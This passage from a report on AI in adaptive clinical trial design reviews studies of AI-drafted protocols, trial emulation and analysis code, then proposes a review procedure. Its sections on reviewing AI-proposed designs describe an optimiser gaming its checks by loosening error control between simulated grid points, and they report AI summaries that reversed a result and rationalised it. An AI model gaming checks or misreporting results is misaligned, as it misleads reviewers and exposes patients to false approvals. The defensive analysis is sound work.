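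StatWhy currently records each test's name, hypothesis and p-value. To cover interim analyses, it would also have to record which patients' data each analysis used and how much of the permitted error the trial had already used up. The contract for a stopping boundary would then require that the thresholds match the plan and that the timing of the analyses doesn't depend on the treatment effect. A theorem would still have to establish that such a boundary keeps the false positive rate within 2.5%, and StatWhy could either assume that theorem or import it from a proof assistant.

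Combination tests would probably be the easiest to add. StatWhy already supports Stouffer's method for combining studies, which uses the same formula as the inverse normal test with equal weights. The new contract would require the weights to match the protocol and the second p-value to use only new patients. A program can check both if the dataset includes enrolment dates. For a trial with several doses, StatWhy would also have to check that the analysis code tests every combination of null hypotheses that closed testing requires.

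### Which check finds which mistake

| Mistake | Tests with known answers | Double programming | StatWhy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arms | Yes, if the test data include a clear effect and go through every program | Yes, if the second programmer starts from the original data | No |
| Missing correction for several tests | Only if someone simulates the error rate | Yes, if the plan specifies the correction | Yes, if all the tests are in the program |
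| A test whose conditions nobody has considered | Rarely | Rarely, because both programmers follow the same plan | Yes, but it can't tell whether the conditions hold |
| Rounding error or a bug in a library | Yes, if the tests include difficult numbers | Yes, if the programs use different libraries | No |
| An ambiguous sentence in the plan | No | Yes, if the programmers read it differently | Only if it leaves out a condition in a contract |
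| A wrong p-value after an unusual interim result | Only if someone thinks to test it | Only if the data include such a result | Yes, if the contracts cover the design |

Code review can find any of these mistakes, and Black calls it "the single most effective measure for finding problems in code". But reviewers get tired and make assumptions without noticing, so review works best alongside the other checks.

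A complete rehearsal with invented data is probably the most useful check for an adaptive trial today. The sponsor can make one dose clearly harmful and another highly beneficial in the invented data, then run every program through to the committee's report. A second programmer should repeat the work from the original data files. StatWhy's approach is worth adding where a program makes many comparisons and a statistician has checked that the contracts suit the trial. The rehearsal has to happen before the first interim analysis, because the committee may act on the results within days.

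## What AI systems do in trial design, and how well

AI systems can draft a protocol, choose patients and endpoints, write simulation and analysis code, and search for a better design. Several studies have tested how well they do this, but only one of those below includes a check of the type I error rate. That study is a record of how AI helped to write a statistics paper. Most of the studies tested language models from 2023 or 2024. Newer models are much stronger, so the studies are a better guide to what to check than to what AI can do today.

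### Drafting protocols

Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, tested GPT-4-Turbo-Preview, a model from late 2023, on 20 real trials published or registered after its training data ended. They gave it the title, summary and treatments of each trial and asked it to fill in the rest. Two clinical experts then compared its answers with the real designs. Its answers matched the real designs on 93% of the treatment arms, 88% of the age and sex requirements, 55% of the eligibility criteria and 53% of the outcome measures. The overall figure of 72% is the average of these four.

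The score for treatment arms is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt already named the treatment. The eligibility score is the share of the model's own criteria that matched the real ones, so the model wasn't penalized for leaving a criterion out. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, though, since two competent teams could choose different follow-up times. Jin and colleagues didn't ask the model for a sample size, a statistical test or an interim analysis, so they could not check type I error.

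Project Loom covered much more of the work. In Clinical Leader's *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI In A Proof-Of-Concept Trial* (2026), Christoph Hornik of i-Cubed, which ran the project, describes AI platforms that started from a short trial synopsis. In one to two weeks, they wrote the protocol documents and consent forms, prepared the ethics review, screened participants through a chatbot, transferred the data and wrote the final report. But none of the platforms could find the eligible patients in a set of synthetic health records without help.

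The interview includes no error rates or model names, and Hornik doesn't mention type I error. The platforms also started from a finished synopsis, so the project is evidence that AI can carry out a trial's paperwork, but not that it can choose a good design.

### Choosing patients and endpoints

EmulatRx, a system from Weill Cornell Medicine, uses health records to estimate how a planned trial might turn out. It picks patients who would have qualified for the trial, compares those who received the treatment with those who didn't, and adjusts for other differences between them. Researchers call this target trial emulation. Five agents (language models that can use tools and exchange messages) share the work. One supervises, one extracts designs from past trials, one turns the eligibility criteria into database queries, one gives medical advice, and one does the statistics. A human expert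 can pause them and correct their decisions.

The EmulatRx paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's announcement, *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*, the system reproduced many treatment effects from past trials, but the announcement doesn't give a number. *TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that uses the system's former name, reports separate tests of the agents with GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and three smaller models.

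GPT-4o was good at reading eligibility criteria. In a set of trials of hydrocortisone for septic shock, it found 96% of the 340 medical concepts that experts had marked, and 87% of what it extracted was correct. Turning criteria into database queries was harder. For five trials with 37 criteria in total, GPT-4o's queries contained 12 errors, and the smaller models' queries contained 47 to 59.

To test the statistics agent, Li and colleagues created four datasets of 1,000 patients in which the treatment multiplied the death rate by 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. The agent's estimates were 0.63, 1.04, 1.75 and 2.81. Its 95% confidence interval for the first dataset, 0.54 to 0.74, excludes the true value, although Li and colleagues conclude that the agent reliably recovers the true effects. All four language models gave identical estimates because they chose the same method for matching patients, so their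 agreement adds little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

Only one of these datasets had no treatment effect, so the test can't measure the false positive rate, which would take thousands of such datasets. The agent's procedure would probably raise that rate, because when the agent finds no significant effect overall, it splits the patients into subgroups and tests each one. If a treatment with no effect is tested at the two-sided 5% level in all patients and then in each half of one split, at least one test will be significant about 11% of the time. With four unrelated splits, as many as the agent tried in an example on kidney injury, the figure is about 25%.

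A false lead of this kind may waste a trial, but it doesn't raise that trial's own error rate, as long as the trial tests the idea on new, randomly assigned patients. The same is true of a badly chosen eligibility criterion.

Li and colleagues' comparisons with real trials had mixed results. For hydrocortisone in septic shock, the agents found slight, non-significant harm, which disagreed with the real trial. For the heart failure drug nesiritide, they estimated a statistically significant 27% reduction in risk. Li and colleagues call this consistent with existing evidence, but ASCEND-HF, the randomised trial the agents were emulating, found no significant reduction in deaths or readmissions.

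The accuracy of an emulation depends heavily on what the records contain. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a project that emulated 32 trials with insurance claims. The correlation between emulated and real results was 0.93 for the 16 trials it could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16, where the claims lacked some element of the design. A sponsor should therefore give an emulation little weight if the records don't include the planned trial's main criteria and outcomes.

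### Writing simulation and analysis code

Padmanabhan and Baker (2025), in *BACTA-GPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, on 32 Bayesian adaptive trials they had written by hand, plus reworded copies. A statistician describes a trial, and the model produces, step by step, a statistical model, priors, code to simulate one trial, and code to simulate many. The researchers tested it on four new trials by reading its answers and running its code. They judged the code accurate but found it struggled with complex requests.

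One of the four test trials measures growth in children, and the published conversation about it contains several mistakes. The statistician asked for a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of the variance. The AI model made the prior uniform on the variance but described it as uniform on the log scale, and the statistician replied "Looks great". When asked to restate its statistical model, the AI dropped a coefficient and changed several priors, which happened to correct the earlier mistake. In the adaptive version, it subtracted the average age when generating patients but not when analysing them. These mistakes don't matter much in a randomised trial with 400 patients, but similar ones could matter in a smaller or more complicated trial.

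The bigger problem is the design, most of which came from the statistician. The trial succeeds if, at the end, the probability that the benefit exceeds 5 units is more than 95%. The assumed true benefit is 6 units, with a standard deviation of 20. With 200 patients per arm, the standard error is 2, so the estimated benefit has to exceed about 8.3 units. The trial therefore has only about a 13% chance of success. Its false positive rate is about 5% if the true benefit is exactly 5 units and almost zero if there is no benefit.

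A few hundred simulated trials would have revealed the low power. Padmanabhan and Baker also asked the model for code to simulate 1,000 trials, but they report neither the power nor the type I error rate.

A more recent test covers analysis code. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes 27 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 between February and July 2026. The data came from 7,802 eyes treated for a common cause of sight loss, and the correct answers came from a published analysis. In nine runs the agent only proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out an analysis plan, and in nine it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

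All nine of the agent's plans chose suitable methods, and the simplest results, such as the median time to reach good vision, were nearly identical in every completed run. The mistakes were in the details of the code and the interpretation:

| Mistake | How often |
|---|---|
| Left 184 eyes out of the first analysis | 7 of 9 runs with the agent's own plan |
| Got the main estimate wrong by including a variable that the plan excluded | 4 of 8 completed runs with the researchers' plan |
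| Didn't check the statistical model's assumptions until told to | 18 of 18 runs |
| Wrote a summary with a clinically important error | 2 of 17 summaries |
| Produced no results | 1 of 18 runs |

The code missed most of these eyes because it treated a cut-off as "more than" instead of "at least", or made an equivalent mistake. A precise plan nearly eliminated this mistake, but some runs still included a variable that the plan said to leave out, even though it explained why. In the four affected runs, the main estimate was 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43. The quality of the agent's own plans also did not reliably predict the quality of its code. The run with the most detailed plan included the variable that its plan had ruled out, while the run with the least detailed plan selected the right patients.

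The two bad summaries would have been serious in a trial. One described a drug as superior on an outcome where the published analysis had found no difference. The other reversed the direction of an effect and then explained why the reversed result made sense.

The same mistakes often appeared in every repetition. All six runs in two of the agent's three operating modes left out the same 184 eyes. A sponsor that used one model as both first and second programmer could therefore get two matching wrong answers. The study did not measure type I error, which would have required repeatedly analyzing data with no effect.

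### What AI and people did in the Cambridge paper

The Cambridge paper on errors after selecting a treatment is the best-documented case of AI working on adaptive trials. Zhao published a record of the work, which took place between 13 and 24 July 2026 and mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

People supplied the research question, a concept note and some preliminary code. They also gave more than three and a half hours of spoken comments and 41 typed messages. They decided the paper's position, which examples and derivations to keep, and which simulation settings to use in the final version. They rejected many of the AI's suggestions, including a new title.

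The AI searched the literature, worked on the definitions and derivations, wrote most of the simulation code and drafted most of the text. Other AI agents reviewed the statistics and mathematics.

The AI's code estimated type I error rates. It simulated two million trials for the main scenario, two million more with no effective treatment, and 200,000 for each of the other effect sizes. Checking the error rate proved useful because an early version of the analysis combined p-values in a way that gave slightly too many false positives when several treatments shared a control group. The AI found the problem and switched to Dunnett's test, which accounts for the shared group.

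Review by other AI agents was less dependable. Early reviewers accepted short arguments that the methods were valid, but later reviewers found that steps were missing. The AI then wrote an appendix to fill the gaps, but Zhao thought it was too long for a short paper and removed it. Separately, a quick test of the code overwrote the main results. The AI noticed and regenerated them.

Zhao notes that the simulation checks don't prove strong control at every parameter value. The paper relies on mathematical arguments for that proof, and the AI also helped develop those arguments. The authors were experts who could recognise a bad suggestion, so the record doesn't show how the same tools would perform for a sponsor without that expertise.

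### Optimising a design's rules

An AI system needs a score to improve when it optimises a design, and *ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial's predicted chance of success. Its agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and start from the protocol of a failed trial and the reason it failed. They propose changes to the eligibility criteria, dose or outcomes, discard any that look unsafe, and score the rest with a separate prediction model built from 20,769 past trials. They repeat this up to five times, guided by the changes that raised the score.

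The agents raised the predicted chance of success for 50 of 60 failed trials, at about 12 cents per trial. The reported average gain is 5.7 percentage points, but the average prediction rose by only 3.5 points, from 69.5% to 73.0%.

It is unclear whether the new protocols are any better. Given one successful trial and one failed one, the prediction model ranks the successful one higher only 66% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of failure. It also predicts one type of failure at a time, so the trials that failed because of safety started with an average predicted success of 79%. The successes in its training data include trials that finished without stopping early or seriously breaking the protocol. An adaptive trial that sensibly stopped for futility could therefore count as a failure.

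Xing and colleagues also compared some of the agents' changes with what sponsors did next. In one case, a trial of eye drops after cataract surgery had enrolled patients too slowly, and the agents' changes partly matched the sponsor's later redesign. These cases were picked because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how often the agents would be right. Xing and colleagues report no check of type I error, and the score doesn't include it.

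None of the systems described here chose its own stopping boundaries, allocation rule or sample size formula, and none of the studies reports a real trial with an adaptive design that an AI proposed. Conventional optimisation has been used on such rules for longer, and the Gittins rule's false positives under drift show what can happen when the score being optimised leaves out the error rate. An AI system that optimises a design needs the type I error limit as a fixed constraint across the whole null region. Otherwise it can raise the chance of success by loosening the test. For example, moving from a one-sided 2.5% test to a 5% test raises power from 80% to 88% with no extra patients.

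## Reviewing a design that an AI has proposed

A limit on the false positive rate constrains an AI system only at the parameter values where someone checks it. An AI can try thousands of designs and submit the one that did best on the same checks the reviewer will read. People who design trials by hand can also cause all the problems below, but they try far fewer designs, and more colleagues usually see the work along the way.

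### False positives where nobody looked

Sklar warns that optimised designs "are incentivized to give false positives in places that are not checked". This can happen without any bad intent, because the easiest way to raise power is to accept weaker evidence. If the checks prevent this only at certain points, a search for higher power will tend to find designs that accept weaker evidence at other points.

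Suppose a trial compares a drug with a control on a symptom score, where higher is better. It has 100 patients per arm, the scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 25, and the sponsor hopes for a benefit of 10 points. The nuisance parameter is the average score on control, which could be from 30 to 70. The optimiser's reward is the power when control patients average 50 and treated patients average 60. Its only constraint is that the simulated false positive rate must be at most 2.5% whether both arms average 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70.

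The ordinary test at 1.96 has 81% power. But if the drug works as hoped, the average of all 200 patients will be close to 55, halfway between two grid points. The optimiser can exploit this with a rule that requires Z above 1.28 if the overall average is between 53 and 57, and above 2.05 otherwise.

| True average in both arms | In the sponsor's simulations? | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40 or 70 | Yes | 2.0% |
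| 50 or 60 | Yes | 2.4% |
| 51 or 59 | No | 3.0% |
| 55 | No | 8.0% |

Power rises to 90%, which the ordinary test would need about 131 patients per arm to reach. The optimiser therefore appears to have saved 31 patients per arm with no drawback. Running a million more simulations at the same five points would only confirm this apparent saving.

A statistician reading this rule would ask what is special about 55. An oddity like this would be much harder to spot in a long table of thresholds or inside a trained model.

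Human planners also use coarse grids, as the dispute over two-stage bioequivalence studies showed. It was reasonable there to doubt that the error rate would jump between grid points, because nobody had searched for a design that passed at those points and failed elsewhere. This reason for doubt is much weaker when an automated search has produced the design.

A large search can also find a design that passes by luck, as can repeated redesign by people. Among 1,000 designs with a true rate of 2.8% at one grid point, about 35 would pass at that point with 10,000 runs each. Rerunning the simulations with new random seeds would expose most of these, but it wouldn't reveal a gap in the grid.

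The problem also arises when the score is a prediction. According to Xing and colleagues, the ClinicalReTrial system tries every combination of its proposed changes if there are fewer than 1,000, and keeps the protocol with the highest predicted success. Suppose 1,000 protocols were equally good and each prediction had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The winner would then look about 6.5 points better than it was. Errors for similar protocols are correlated, so the real overstatement is probably smaller, but the system's reported average gain was only 5.7 points.

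### One mistake in every document

If the same AI writes the design, the simulator and the report, a single mistake can pass every check. Suppose a trial tests its data halfway and again at the end, with a threshold of 1.96 each time. The AI's simulator runs every trial to its full size and overwrites the halfway result with the final one, so a false positive at halfway is counted only if the final test is also significant. The simulated false positive rate is 2.5%, but the real rate is 4.2%.

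This mistake is hard to notice because it gives the answer everyone hoped for. The same system then writes in the report that the two looks at the data need no correction. Rerunning the code does not reveal the mistake, because the result is 2.5% again.

Dividing the work among several agents may not help much. ClinicalReTrial has several agents but relies on its prediction model to score their proposals. It also stores the kinds of change that raised the score in earlier trials and uses them as a starting point in later trials. A flaw in the prediction model could therefore affect one trial after another.

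A human statistician working alone can make the same mistake in the protocol and the code. AI makes it cheap to add a second programmer, but this should be a different model, because repeated runs of one model often produce the same mistakes. Even different models may have learned the same bad practices from similar training data.

### Too many designs, or too intricate

If a two-arm trial has 50 patients per arm at the interim analysis, and each patient either responds or doesn't, there are 51 × 51, or 2,601, possible interim results. An optimiser can choose a different second-stage size for each. With three drugs and a control, there are nearly 6.8 million possible results. *AI and innovation in clinical trials* (Badani, Ynoe de Moraes and colleagues, 2025) discusses going further by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to adapt trials in real time. The rule for adapting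 the trial might then exist only as a trained model.

A data monitoring committee would see one line of such a rule, for example an instruction to enrol 137 more patients. If a typo had changed 137 to 37, the committee would be unlikely to notice. It would also struggle to judge when to override the rule, because it couldn't tell what the rule was for.

People have designed intricate trials for years, and response-adaptive designs already change allocation in ways that few doctors could work out by hand. Whether a person or an AI proposed an intricate design, the sponsor should compare it with the best simple version, such as one with three possible sample sizes. If the intricate design needs only a few patients fewer, the simple one is the better choice because people can check it.

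The number of designs is a less immediate problem, since a sponsor normally submits only one per trial. But AI may lead more sponsors to submit designs they would once have found too laborious. Sklar says FDA's process for complex innovative designs takes 240 days, so even a modest increase could cause a queue. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says the agency's drug centre had experience with over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* gives a later figure of more than 800. These counts cover all uses of AI, so they don't show that reviewers of trial designs are overloaded.

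### A valid trial that helps the wrong people

Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 0.4 standard deviations in younger patients and 0.1 in older ones. A trial that enrols equal numbers of both needs about 340 patients per arm for 90% power, while one that excludes older patients needs about 130. An optimiser rewarded for small trials would exclude them, and the false positive rate would still be 2.5%. If most people with the disease are older, the trial would then provide almost no evidence about how well the drug works for most patients.

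An optimiser could also choose an outcome that changes quickly but matters little to patients, or shorten follow-up so that late harms don't appear. ClinicalReTrial's agents may add eligibility criteria based on biomarkers, which can be sensible when a biomarker predicts who will benefit. But its score doesn't account for the patients these criteria exclude, who are left without evidence about the treatment.

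Sponsors already have commercial reasons to make such choices, so this risk is the least specific to AI. But someone has to write down the AI's objective, and a reviewer can ask to see it, which makes it easier to inspect than a company's informal preferences.

### What regulators require

The main American document is FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). It covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and also work such as drafting a submission, provided this doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results.

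FDA's draft doesn't list proposing a trial design among its examples of AI use, but it names two programmes in which sponsors can discuss AI in trial designs, the Center for Clinical Trial Innovation and the meeting programme for complex innovative designs. The most sensible reading is that the draft applies when FDA would rely on the AI's output as evidence, for example if the AI's simulations are the only support for the error rate. On that reading, it wouldn't apply if the AI only suggested the design and a theorem establishes the error rate, because FDA would rely on the theorem. FDA recommends that sponsors ask if they aren't sure.

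FDA sets out seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible. Applied to a proposed design, they might look like this:

1. Define the question: does this design keep its false positive rate within 2.5%?
2. Define the context of use: what the AI produced, and what other evidence there is.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the AI and how bad a wrong decision would be.
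4. Plan how to establish credibility, with more work for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the AI's output is good enough for this use.

A false approval is serious, so the risk in step 3 is high if the AI's simulations are the only evidence. Independent evidence lowers the risk. In an FDA example, an AI checks how full medicine vials are. A mistake would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by other means, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

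FDA also says that the data used to test a model should be independent of the data used to develop it. The equivalent for a trial design is to test it on scenarios that the optimiser didn't use. FDA doesn't make this connection in the draft or ask for a bound over the whole null region.

The draft isn't binding, and it was probably still a draft in early December 2026. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reported in June that FDA was working through more than 1,400 comments. In November, FDA (2026) still described advancing a regulatory framework for AI as a priority. Under an executive order, it now calls AI "Super Intelligence". *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on assuring the software of AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

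In January 2026, EMA and FDA jointly published ten principles (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence, including in clinical trials, but don't mention trial design specifically. The most relevant ones are to validate in proportion to the risk, keep traceable records of analytical decisions, and test the complete system, including how people work with the AI. The principles aren't formal guidance for industry (Bleifer, *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, 2026). More detailed European guidance on AI in clinical development was still being scoped in June, with completion planned for 2027 (EMA, 2026).

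Neither document gives a specific test for a design that an AI has proposed. The ordinary guidance on adaptive trials applies whoever or whatever designed the trial, so a sponsor still has to justify the design and its error rate.

### Regulators' own use of AI

FDA staff can use Elsa, a language model that helps write and summarise reports. In December 2025, the agency announced plans for AI agents to support reviews before approval. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have made the pace of these plans uncertain. European regulators are working on tools for finding information, drafting and summarising.

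Such tools could save a reviewer hours on a long simulation report. But a summary of the optimised trial above would correctly state that the error rate stayed below 2.5% in all five scenarios, and the reviewer would still have to ask about 55. If the sponsor and the regulator use similar models, the regulator's model may also fail to flag a weak argument that the sponsor's model wrote. Reviewers would benefit more from using AI to rebuild simulations and search for bad scenarios than from using it to summarise reports.

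### A review procedure

The order of these steps matters, because a later check means little if the design can still change.

1. Freeze the design. The sponsor gives the reviewer the rules, the analysis code, the null region and the error limit, and changes nothing afterwards. If an AI model will make decisions during the trial, its exact version has to be frozen too. This prevents the sponsor from adjusting the design to fit the later tests. It costs little except flexibility, since any change means repeating the steps that follow.

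2. Have independent people or tools rebuild the simulator. They should work from the protocol and not see the AI's code. Both simulators should then process the same invented patients, so that the reviewers can compare decisions trial by trial. A bug that affects one trial in 1,000 would cause about ten disagreements in 10,000 trials, but it would change the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the Monte Carlo margin. This step catches coding mistakes and ambiguous rules. It can't catch a bad rule that both simulators follow correctly. It might take days for a simple trial and weeks for a platform trial.

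3. Test on scenarios withheld from the designer. The reviewer picks some null scenarios at random and others near the highest reported rates, and adds drift, dropout and delayed outcomes. In the symptom score example, ten random averages between 30 and 70 have a 93% chance of including at least one where the error rate is above the limit. If the bad values took up only 1% of the range, the chance would be about 10%. The computing is usually cheap, but each set of scenarios works only once. After the designer has seen the results, the next version needs a new set.

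4. Demand a bound over the whole null region. A theorem is best, and CSE can provide a bound when there are few unknown parameters. In the example, CSE's bound halfway between the five grid points is 100%, so the optimised design would fail immediately. A design with a simulated rate of 2% everywhere would need about 140 grid points to cover the same range when the drug has no effect. This step finds any breach between the grid points, as long as the model of the patients is right. It costs computing time and some power, and it may force the sponsor to simplify the design.

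5. Leave the assumptions and the patients' interests to accountable people. A named statistician should answer for the model and the range of parameter values. Doctors, patients and an ethics committee should judge who may join, what the trial measures and what it asks of participants. They can catch a valid trial that answers the wrong question. The cost is mostly time, and reasonable people may disagree about the result.

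The people in step 5 should also approve the optimiser's objective before it runs. If they first see the design after the other four steps, everyone will have strong reasons not to start again.

A sponsor can skip some of this for a simple design. If the AI proposes a standard two-look trial with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, the theorem already covers the null region, and the reviewer mainly has to check that the code and the patients meet its assumptions. The full procedure is for designs that depend on simulation, and it would be just as useful when a person proposes them.

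### Can AI make review stronger?

It is largely true that AI will make review better, because it can produce proofs and stress tests with far less effort than people can. In a 2021 talk, Sklar suggested that proof could answer the worry about "black box" optimisation, and that automated validation could reduce the burden on regulators. A reviewer could accept a Lean proof even from the AI that designed the trial, after checking that the theorem describes the right trial.

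Stress tests can work in a similar way. The reviewer gives a second AI the frozen design and rewards it for finding the highest false positive rate. In the example, it might start at an average of 50, where the rate is 2.4%, move to 51, where it is 3.0%, and continue until it reaches 8.0% at 55. The reviewer doesn't have to trust this AI, because anyone can check the result by simulating the trial at 55. But if the AI finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that the design is sound.

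The designer also must not have access to the second AI. If the sponsor can run the same stress test thousands of times while optimising, the final design will be one whose flaws the test happens to miss. A sound bound over the whole region doesn't have this weakness. Even if an optimiser tries a million designs against it, every design that passes stays within the limit under the assumed model, apart from the stated risk of simulation error.

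The optimiser can still exploit the model itself. If the model leaves out drift, for instance, a search for high statistical power may favour allocation rules that are especially vulnerable to drift, and no proof within that model will show the problem. If proofs were easy to produce, reviewers could therefore spend less time on calculations and more on whether patients will behave as the model assumes.
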